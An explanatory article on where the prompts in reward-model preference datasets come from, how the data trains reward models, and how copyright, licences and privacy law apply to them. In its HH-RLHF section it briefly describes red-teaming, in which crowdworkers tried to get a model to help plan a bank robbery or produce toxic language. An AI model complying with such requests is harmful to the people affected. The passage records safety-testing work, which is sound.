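# Where the prompts in reward-model preference datasets come from, and how they are licensed

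## What a preference dataset contains and who holds rights in it

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that records which response a person or an AI model preferred. A prompt can be a single request or a whole conversation that ends with a user's message. AI companies and academic groups use these datasets to train reward models, which score responses to prompts. Developers then train a chatbot further by scoring its answers with the reward model and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

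Some developers pay people to write prompts. Others take them from internet forums, people's conversations with chatbots, or older datasets. The source determines which requests the reward model is trained on and whose permission a developer may need before publishing the dataset.

In an invented record, a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord, a Mr Okafor, has ignored three messages about damp in the bathroom. The tenant pastes in a draft letter of about a hundred words and asks for a firmer version that stays polite. The tenant's whole message, including the draft letter, is the prompt. Response A is a new version of the letter that keeps most of the tenant's sentences and adds a deadline. Response B is a list of eight tips for writing to landlords. A paid worker picks A, and that choice is the label. Some datasets also store a rating or a written reason, but a record doesn't need either.

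### How a reward model learns from such records

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

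Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose, partway through training, the reward model scores the new letter at 1.2 and the list of tips at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model gives the letter a 69% chance of being preferred. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the worker's choice. The worker picked the letter, so the penalty is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the worker had picked the tips, it would have been −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to shrink the penalty, which widens the gap in the letter's favour. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − 0.69, so a model that already scores the letter far above the tips barely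 changes.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this penalty for the reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because pairs from the same prompt closely resemble each other. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same training step solved the problem. Counting a dataset's comparisons can therefore make it look much larger than counting its prompts would.

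Since only the gap between the two scores matters, adding 5 to both changes nothing, and the number added could be different for every prompt. The labels only compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't show how an answer to the tenant compares with an answer to somebody else's chemistry question. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

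### Three draws: the prompt, the responses, the label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

The developer draws a prompt $p$ from some source, collects two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$ to it, usually from language models, and gets a label $y$ from whoever judges them. In the invented record, the prompt happened to come from a tenant with a damp bathroom. A different chatbot might have written two letters and no tips, and a different worker might have preferred the tips.

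That last possibility is realistic. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy when those labellers' work was in the training data, and 69.6% when it was not.

The second draw limits what the labels can reveal. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" to mean the features that differ between the two responses in a dataset. Their example is a dataset in which the two responses to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional in outlook. It cannot measure which outlook people prefer, however many of them label it. Likewise, if both chatbots had answered the tenant with a letter, the record would not show any preference between letters and tips.

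The same reasoning extends to the first draw, though Movva and colleagues do not take it there. The total training penalty is a sum over the records in the dataset. If none of the prompt writers pasted in a draft letter or wrote in Yoruba, the sum has no term for such prompts. The reward model will still score them, as it does any text, but it extrapolates those scores from other prompts, without any labels to correct them. This is why coverage matters, meaning the range of tasks, languages, topics and people that the prompts represent.

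Extrapolation sometimes works. Over 96% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data were in English, but the finished chatbot still followed some instructions in other languages. Failures are hard to detect because developers usually test a reward model on records held back from the same dataset, and those records have the same gaps.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran a comparison that suggests how much the source of prompts can matter. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3 on public compilations of language tasks, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. They fine-tuned a third on answers their labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts, part of a wider collection that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model to the third model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. The researchers attribute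 this partly to coverage. Public collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The evidence is only suggestive, because the answers differed along with the prompts, the test prompts came from the same customer base as the third model's data, and the comparison did not test reward models.

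Movva and colleagues tried to predict labels from a numerical summary of the responses, and adding the text of the prompt did not improve the predictions. They guess that a good response already reveals most of the prompt. Response A, for instance, makes it fairly obvious that somebody has a landlord and a damp bathroom. So prompts could still matter a great deal through the responses they bring about.

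### Four layers of rights in one record

A lawyer would want to know the provenance of the tenant's record, meaning who wrote each part, where the compiler collected it, and what the compiler did to it. Four parties might have a claim to the record: the tenant who wrote the prompt, the source of the responses, the worker who supplied the label, and the organisation that compiled the record together with thousands of others.

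In the United States, copyright requires a human author and a little creativity. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of how those rules apply to AI. It cites *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, under which a work needs extremely little creativity but hard work alone is not enough. Protection begins when the author fixes the work in a tangible form, so the author doesn't need to register it.

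The Office accepts that a prompt may be copyrightable if it is creative enough. A hundred-word letter of complaint very probably qualifies, while a request for the capital of Peru very probably does not. Adobe, however, told the Office that a prompt is only an idea, and that copyright does not protect ideas. That argument is hard to apply to the tenant's prompt, which contains a finished piece of writing. A large prompt collection will therefore hold some protected texts and many unprotected ones, with no clear line between them. Longer conversations are more complicated still, because the prompt includes the chatbot's earlier replies (assistant turns) as well as the person's messages (user turns).

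Ordinary copyright applies to responses written by people, such as forum posts. For AI outputs, the U.S. Copyright Office concludes that prompting alone does not make the user an author, given how current systems work. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how they are expressed. For example, when the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, the system set the cat's breed and pose and added an incongruous human hand to hold the paper. Running the same prompt again gave a much different cat. The Office says revising a prompt many times does not make the user an author either, because each attempt still leaves the result to chance and copyright does not reward effort. It leaves open that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors.

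By this reasoning, nobody owns the list of tips in Response B. Response A is different because it contains the tenant's own sentences, and the Office treats human work that remains perceptible in an output as still belonging to its author. It registered a picture called *Rose Enigma*, which an artist made by feeding a hand-drawn illustration into an AI system, but limited the registration to the parts of the drawing that remained visible. A developer who deletes the tenant's prompt and publishes only Response A therefore still publishes the tenant's writing.

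The US Copyright Office rejected the idea that a user becomes the author of an output by choosing it, quoting a Columbia Law School centre's view that the "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". It did not discuss preference labels, but a labeller's choice of one response over another looks like an even weaker claim to authorship. A labeller who wrote a paragraph explaining the choice would have a stronger claim to that paragraph. In practice, a labeller's contract usually assigns any such rights to the employer.

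The compiler of a preference dataset can hold copyright in the creative selection and arrangement of its contents, even when the contents belong to other people or to nobody. For example, the US Copyright Office's registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* covered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images, which were generated with Midjourney. Someone who picks 10,000 prompts by judgement has a better claim than someone who copies a whole server log into a file. European Union law, unlike US law, also gives a separate database right to makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, whether or not they were creative.

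American courts have backed the Office in the simplest case, where no human is claimed as the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture he described as made by a machine alone, and lost in two federal courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case.

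A second dispute is closer to the case of chatbot responses, because a person wrote the prompts. Jason Allen used Midjourney extensively to make a picture, retouched it, and won a prize with it at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the picture is not copyrightable as it came out of Midjourney. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that the case was still before the court in July.

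All of this is American law, but datasets are also used in other countries. In *AI has no copyright?*, Andres (2026) argues that the popular belief that AI works have no copyright rests on a handful of US cases. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023. Andres also points to software, where Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code. If none of that code had copyright, a very profitable industry would be producing work that was largely in the public domain. A dataset compiler who assumes that AI responses are free for anyone to use is probably safe in the United States today, but less clearly so elsewhere.

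### Licences, provider terms and privacy law

A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work on stated conditions. Six of them account for most public preference data:

- CC0: the rights holder gives up copyright as far as the law allows, and anyone may use the work for anything.
- CC-BY: anyone may copy, change and sell the work, with credit to its author.
- CC-BY-NC: as CC-BY, but for non-commercial purposes only.
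- ODC-BY: anyone may use the database, with credit; the permission covers the collection and not necessarily the items inside it.
- MIT: a short software licence under which anyone may use, change and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text.
- Apache 2.0: a longer software licence with similar freedoms, an express grant of patent rights, and a duty to mark changed files.

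CC-BY, MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences because they allow commercial use with few conditions. Dataset publishers often choose MIT or Apache 2.0 even though both were meant for code.

A publisher can license only the rights it holds. Suppose the compiler of the tenant's record releases the whole collection under ODC-BY. A company that downloads it has permission to use the compilation. Whether it may also use the letter to Mr Okafor depends on what the tenant agreed to, which the company can't determine from the licence file. The same problem can arise under any of the other five licences if the publisher never obtained rights from the people who wrote the prompts, and it gets worse when later compilers merge collections and lose track of the original licences.

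Provider terms are the contract between a chatbot's user and the company that runs it. They apply independently of copyright, so even if nobody owns response B, the tenant may have accepted limits on its use, such as a ban on training a competing model with it. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, so a stranger who later downloads the record may not be bound by the tenant's promise.

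Privacy law protects a different person, Mr Okafor, who is named in the record. He wrote none of it and accepted no terms, so he has no copyright or contractual rights in it. But his name, together with a complaint about a property he lets, is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and an organisation subject to the regulation needs a lawful basis for publishing it. He keeps his privacy rights even if the tenant releases the letter under CC0.

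American courts are still deciding whether a developer needs the rights holder's permission to train on protected material. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

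### InstructGPT and what laboratories disclose

A laboratory that never publishes its preference data avoids some of these problems, because it needs permission to train on the prompts but not to publish them. InstructGPT shows how OpenAI did this in 2022.

OpenAI's labellers wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom submitted the plain instructions that the researchers needed. The labellers wrote three kinds of prompt: any task they could think of, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what applicants on OpenAI's waiting list had said they wanted to do. Once an early InstructGPT model was running, most of the prompts came from its users. The final comparison data contained 10,111 prompts from labellers and 40,983 from customers across the training and validation sets.

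The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified users that it could train on what they typed there. Ouyang and colleagues excluded data from customers who had built the models into their own products. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from each user, and kept each user's prompts within a single split of the data. They also filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts. In the tenant's case, this filter should have removed Mr Okafor's name.

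These choices limited the dataset's coverage. People experimenting on a test page may not ask for the same things as people using a finished product. About 40 contractors did the judging instead of the users, so they had to infer what each customer had wanted. They were told to skip prompts that were too unclear, which made real users' confusing requests the most likely to drop out. Outsiders cannot check how much this mattered because OpenAI did not release the dataset. Even the example prompts in the paper's main text are fictional ones that the researchers wrote to resemble real usage.

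That is still more than most later documents offer. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) checked the published documentation of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) against ten questions, including how the developers selected their prompts and whether they filtered the resulting data. Chalkidis found that the companies mostly do explain how they use preference data in training, but that details of prompt selection and filtering are missing, and that transparency has become a particular problem in recent work. The survey ends with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it doesn't cover what the companies have published about newer models. It is also limited to what companies chose to write down, and if a system card doesn't mention prompts, they could have come from customers' conversations, paid writers, AI-generated requests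 or a mixture.

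## HH-RLHF, Open Assistant, PRISM and Community Alignment: prompts written by recruited people

Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, some developers want to publish their prompts. They can get permission in advance by recruiting people to write prompts for the dataset. Four public preference datasets collected their prompts this way. The recruits were American crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, unpaid volunteers for Open Assistant, and paid participants from several countries for PRISM and Community Alignment.

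### HH-RLHF: crowdworkers and Anthropic's early models

Anthropic published HH-RLHF in 2022. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model. About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and most of the rest came from freelancers on Upwork.

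Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they invited only US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, because spot-checks had suggested that data from the site's wider workforce was worse. They then looked at the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators in the whole HH-RLHF dataset.

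The workers did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text, such as answering a question or editing a document. At each turn the model gave two responses, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to make the model misbehave, either by asking for help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or by provoking toxic language. They then picked the *more harmful* response.

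That choice shaped the later prompts, because a prompt includes the conversation so far. By the third turn of a red-teaming conversation, the prompt contains two assistant turns that the worker selected as the worse response. The dataset therefore has fewer examples of how a chatbot should respond when a user tries again after a polite refusal. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue from the better response.

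Nearly all the responses came from Anthropic's own language models, which had 52 billion parameters. The first behaved much like a raw language model given sample conversations to imitate. For a later batch, a model wrote several responses, usually 16, and an early reward model picked the best. In the final batch, workers talked to models that Anthropic had trained on earlier choices and updated about once a week.

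Across these batches, the workers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so the dataset has only around 40,000 opening messages. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the worker chose the weakest preference on the scale. In a sample of the remaining comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

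Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, without distinguishing the workers' messages from the model's. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in the Indian government's data portal, also lists the licence as MIT. So does Hugging Face's *hh-rlhf*, a small extract of the opening messages on a dataset-sharing website. Anthropic describes the data as "intended for research purposes", but the MIT licence contains no such limit. Each line of the preference files contains a pair of texts marked "chosen" and "rejected" but doesn't identify the worker, so developers can't reduce the influence of the most prolific workers.

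### Open Assistant: volunteers on both sides of the conversation

Open Assistant began as an attempt by volunteers to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 of them contributed. The project's website offered them small tasks: writing an opening prompt, continuing a conversation as the user, replying as the assistant, rating a message, or ranking several replies. People therefore wrote most of the responses as well as the prompts, often after looking things up.

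The data forms trees because a message could receive several replies, and each reply could lead to a different conversation. Any path from the opening prompt to a later user turn counts as a prompt here, and the competing replies to it are the responses. Several volunteers ranked the replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule.

Kilcher and colleagues count messages and trees instead of comparisons. The full release has 161,443 messages, about 8,600 of them synthetic, in 66,497 trees. Of those trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, and just 10,968 are complete. Many people wrote opening prompts, but writing good replies was hard work, so the website chose at random which prompts to continue.

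Little is known about the volunteers beyond a survey on the project's chat server, which 270 people answered. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The most active contributors were probably the most likely to answer, so the figures may not describe the other 13,000 volunteers. But a small number of very active people contributed a large share of the dataset, so the figures may be more representative of the dataset than of the volunteers.

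The messages are in 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community, and thank one of them, Carlos Santana. Each language's share of the data thus depends more on who heard about the project than on how many people speak the language.

Open Assistant releases its prompts, replies and rankings under Apache 2.0, and it told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset. Replies that volunteers wrote themselves also raise no question about model providers' terms of use. Kilcher and colleagues tried to prevent copying but concede that some people may have used automated tools. The licence would not cover a magazine article that a volunteer had pasted in.

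Using human replies also had a technical drawback. Reward models are used to score text from AI models, but this one was trained on text written by people. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this mismatch partly explains why training with their reward models brought smaller and less consistent gains than OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

A later criticism of both HH-RLHF and Open Assistant is that their prompts are simple and their responses weak. The 2024 paper introducing Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset argued that older permissively licensed datasets, including these two, needed updating as chatbots improved. Bai and colleagues had already found an example of the problem when they gave their reward models two human-written answers to a question about American presidential elections. In one, the writer admitted not knowing the answer. The other was fluent and detailed but wrong, putting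 the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538). The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained only responses from their own models, which did not write like that.

The criticism is a fair warning against using the datasets today, but it is less fair to the people who made them. Anthropic needed to rank the responses of its 2022 models, so comparisons between those responses were the right data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues raise the separate question of whether feedback like HH-RLHF's is good enough to make models safer. This was still unclear despite the dataset's wide use, so they audited its content by hand and with automated tools.

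### PRISM: the same people under three instructions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, whereas HH-RLHF and Open Assistant provide little information about the people who labelled the data. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought an AI should behave, and then talked to chatbots.

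The PRISM participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. When *PRISM-X* (2026), a study that reuses the data, describes them as coming from 75 countries, it is counting countries of birth. To broaden the sample, Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched groups in the United Kingdom and the United States and ran 33 recruitment rounds elsewhere. They acknowledge that the sample still leans white, Western and educated. Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English.

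In PRISM, each participant's opening prompt went to up to four chatbots from a pool of 21. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot, which gave two responses at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations, containing 27,172 user turns and 68,371 rated responses. The ratings convert easily into comparisons, because the higher-rated of two responses counts as the preferred one.

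Each participant was supposed to hold six conversations, two under each of three instructions. One instruction invited them to talk about anything. Another asked for "something important to you or that represents your values", and the last for something controversial in their community, culture or country. When Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into topics, the instructions turned out to have a clear effect:

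| Instruction | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|
| Anything | popular culture, recipes, travel recommendations |
| Values | managing relationships, job searches, religion and spirituality |
| Controversy | abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict |

If the tenant with the damp bathroom had signed up for PRISM, they might have responded to the open instruction by pasting in the letter to Mr Okafor. If asked for something that represents their values, they would more likely have typed "Should landlords be allowed to evict families in winter?" A good response to that question is a careful discussion, and labels on two such discussions would not train a reward model to judge a rewritten letter.

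Kirk and colleagues wanted this effect because they were looking for subjects on which people disagree. PRISM is therefore useful for studying disagreement but is a poor sample of everyday requests. Even the open instruction may not have produced ordinary use. Among participants who had used chatbots before, 49% had used them for research overviews, 37% for professional work and 27% for help with programming. Yet PRISM's prompts average 13 words, much shorter than the tenant's hundred-word draft. The researchers also told the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer (the answers averaged 89), which leaves little room for a research overview or a working program.

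PRISM is the only one of the four datasets whose publishers put different licences on the human and AI text. The human-written text, including the prompts, is under CC-BY-4.0, while the chatbots' responses are under CC-BY-NC-4.0, which rules out commercial use. Anyone who uses the responses must also follow the terms of the company that made each chatbot. One prompt might have responses from GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Mistral 7B, which would mean checking four sets of terms.

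The permissive licence on PRISM's prompts is therefore of limited use to a company that wants to train a commercial reward model. The company can generate new responses to the prompts, but it would also need new labels, because PRISM's ratings apply only to the old responses. Zhang and colleagues did this for a research experiment, using a Llama model to write new responses to PRISM's prompts and GPT-4o to choose between them.

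### Community Alignment: five languages and many AI-written openers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then built Community Alignment, a larger dataset with similar aims. In 2025, a data-labelling company recruited 3,603 people for it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English.

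Recruiting a representative group proved difficult. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues recruited a second round of annotators to correct the imbalances and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. All annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's quality checkers had to read their explanations. This excluded Hindi speakers with no English, even though the dataset includes comparisons in Hindi.

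Zhang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 to generate 1,146 opening prompts for the Community Alignment dataset, because they wanted many annotators to judge the same prompt, which rarely happens when people write their own. Professional translators put these prompts into the other four languages. When the results were too vague, the researchers told the model to add detail, so a request for help with a company culture statement could become a request from a luxury hair salon chain. Annotators wrote every later user turn, and after finishing the prepared prompts they also wrote their own openers. According to Meta's *Community Alignment*, annotators' own prompts opened about 27% of the conversations in the first release. A field in the data marks whether each opener was prepared or written by an annotator.

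The openers written by Llama and those written by annotators have nearly opposite gaps. Zhang and colleagues told Llama not to generate prompts about physical or mental health, politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. They gave the annotators PRISM's values instruction, which suggests religion, family and politics as topics. They say they included annotators' own prompts to cover real-world uses better, but the values instruction works against that aim, for the reason the tenant's case illustrates. An everyday question about a rash or a prescription fits neither set of instructions well.

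Llama 3.3 also wrote the responses, four per turn. At the first turn, one was its ordinary answer and the other three came from a request for responses that "represent diverse values". At later turns, all four came from such a request. Zhang and colleagues requested diverse responses because chatbots' ordinary ones are often too alike to reveal what people disagree about.

The annotator picked one of the four responses, and the dataset contains 233,319 such choices. Zhang and colleagues compare that total with 169,352 comparisons for HH-RLHF and 27,172 for PRISM, but the units differ. An HH-RLHF comparison is one pair, while a choice from four responses gives three pairs, each matching the winner with one of the others. Counted in pairs, Community Alignment contains about 700,000. As with InstructGPT's rankings, though, pairs from one prompt add less information than their number suggests.

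Meta released the whole dataset under CC-BY-4.0, with no separate licence for the responses. However, under Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement*, anyone who uses the model's outputs to train an AI model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". This condition probably does not apply to a company that has only downloaded the dataset, because the company may never have accepted the agreement and Meta offered the responses under CC-BY. A careful company would still ask Meta before relying on that.

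### What commissioning secures and what it costs

Commissioning prompts gives a developer clearer rights than other ways of getting them, because the developer and the writer can agree on terms before anything is written. A contract can transfer the writer's copyright, or the writer can agree to an open licence. Kirk and colleagues told participants in a consent form that they planned to release the data, and gave them 14 days to withdraw it. The developer can also ask writers to leave out private details, as Zhang and colleagues did when they instructed annotators not to include names, addresses or anything else that could identify them.

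This protection is strongest for the prompts and labels. How the responses can be licensed depends on who produced them. Anthropic and Meta used their own models, and Open Assistant relied mainly on volunteers, so each could release its whole dataset under one permissive licence. Kirk and colleagues could not do this because they used other organisations' chatbots. A developer that wants a commercially usable dataset therefore has to plan for the responses as carefully as for the prompts.

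PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour. They took 70 minutes on average, so they earned about £10.50 each and £15,750 in total. That is about 58p for each of the 27,172 user turns, excluding the recruitment website's fees, chatbot use and the researchers' time. At the same rate, a million turns would cost about £580,000. Community Alignment paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so an hour of their work cost much more. Open Assistant saved on wages by using volunteers, but had to attract them with points and leaderboards and accept whoever came.

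The tasks are also artificial, because recruits have to think of something to ask, while ordinary users usually arrive with a problem. Recruits seldom bring a half-finished document or a broken program, and they lose nothing if the response is useless. Payment can also distort the labels. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some participants gave a bad chatbot the top rating because it would be more entertaining to talk to.

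Recruiting more people widens the range of prompts, but asking the same people for more prompts may not help much. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspected that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards esoteric subjects. Such prompts add variety, but they may not resemble the requests that the developer's chatbot will later receive.

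## Stanford Human Preferences: Reddit posts as prompts and votes as labels

Internet forums hold millions of questions, along with competing answers and readers' votes on them. In early 2023, Stanford researchers turned such threads into a preference dataset called Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). It contains 385,563 comparisons from 18 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. Each prompt is the title and text of a post, the responses are two comments under it, and the label comes from the votes on those comments.

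### How votes become a label

A comment's score on Reddit is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments tend to score higher because they have had longer to collect votes. The Stanford researchers therefore kept a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later.

Suppose the tenant with the damp bathroom posts in the legaladvice subreddit at 9:00, asking what to do about a landlord who ignores messages. Three people reply:

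| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: report the damp to the council | 9:10 | 40 |
| B: send a dated letter and keep a copy | 12:10 | 65 |
| C: find somewhere else to live | 15:10 | 20 |

B beat A despite starting three hours later, so this pair enters the dataset with B as the preferred response. A also outscored C, but A had a six-hour head start, and nobody can tell whether readers liked it more or just saw it more. That pair is out, and so is B against C. (Anyone who checks the dataset's card will find the timing condition backwards in the list of selection rules. The introduction and the description of the data fields have it the right way round.)

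The rule removes the advantage of a head start, but it discards good answers that came early. If A had scored 90, the post would have produced no comparisons, so the dataset would lack the readers' favourite answer.

A different bias remains because Reddit shows scores to voters. If B's first few readers happened to like it, later readers saw that it already had upvotes. The Stanford researchers cite a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, which found that a high score attracts more upvotes, and warn that people voting independently might have chosen differently. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters favour informality and jokes.

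The researchers took up to 50 comments per post, so a single post could in theory produce 1,225 pairs, and the same comment can appear in many of them. They advise developers to limit the number of pairs from each post, and to consider using only pairs in which one score is at least double the other, which would exclude the pair of A (40) and B (65).

### Advice and explanations, but no editing or debugging

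The researchers chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and readers value helpful, reasonably objective answers. Grouped by subject, the comparisons look like this:

| Subject | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Cooking and baking | 98,014 |
| Engineering and cars | 66,391 |
| Academic careers and human resources | 44,584 |
| Debates in which the poster invites others to change their view | 41,646 |
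| Questions about fictional worlds | 32,945 |
| Physics and general science | 23,552 |
| Law | 23,287 |
| History, philosophy, anthropology and social science | 22,555 |
| Simple explanations of anything | 21,676 |
| Human and animal medicine | 10,913 |

The Reddit prompts fill some of the gaps in commissioned data. For example, people post everyday questions about rashes in the askdocs subreddit, but such questions fitted neither set of instructions for Community Alignment.

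However, people don't use a forum the way they use a chatbot. The tenant might ask strangers about the law on damp, but would be unlikely to post the draft letter to Mr Okafor and ask them to make it firmer. None of the 18 subreddits is about programming, so a reward model can learn little from SHP about fixing a broken script. SHP also has no back-and-forth conversations, because each prompt is a single post.

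The collection method narrowed the coverage further. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, used Reddit's search function to find similar ones, and dropped posts that scored below 10. Questions that matter only to the person asking are therefore unlikely to be included. The researchers also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

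A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, correctly predicted 72.8% of the labels in SHP's test set. The Stanford researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars.

### What the card says about rights

The licensing statement on SHP's card, dated 1 March 2023, does not name a standard licence. The researchers write that they followed the terms of Reddit's API, the interface through which programs fetch the site's data, when they scraped it. They had no written agreement with the company. They write that under those terms, users own their posts, and Reddit gives people who use the API a "non-exclusive, non-transferable, non-sublicensable, and revocable license to copy and display" them.

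Reddit's permission is a weak basis for a public dataset. It was neither transferable nor sublicensable, so Stanford could not pass it on to people who download SHP. Reddit could also revoke it. And permission to copy and display a post does not obviously include permission to train a model on it.

The statement neither allows nor forbids commercial use. A company cannot treat this as consent, because the people who wrote the posts keep their copyright unless they agree otherwise. It would need permission from thousands of pseudonymous users, or a legal exception such as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

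The researchers point out that Facebook had also released a dataset of Reddit questions without a licence, in 2019, and that, as far as they knew, so had Pushshift, a project that published archives of the entire site. These examples show that the practice was common, but they don't give anyone rights in the posts. The researchers also disclaim responsibility for what others do with SHP and reserve the right to modify "this license", although they never set one out.

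### Reddit summaries and Stack Exchange answers

An older dataset, from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), combines Reddit posts with labels from paid workers. The researchers began with about 3 million posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 from subreddits that a general reader could follow, and had the workers compare summaries of these posts. The labels don't depend on who commented first or on what other voters thought. But every prompt asks for a summary, so the dataset covers only one task.

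Later papers report different numbers of comparisons. *From r to Q* (2024) gives 64,832, while *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 93,000 for training and 86,000 for validation, some of them about news articles. Researchers still use the data, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) and *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

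The summarisation data has separate licences for the comparisons and the posts. OpenAI could license the comparisons because it had hired the labellers. The posts came from Webis, a German research group that had published them under CC-BY-4.0. But Webis did not write them, so its licence may cover only the collection, not the posts themselves.

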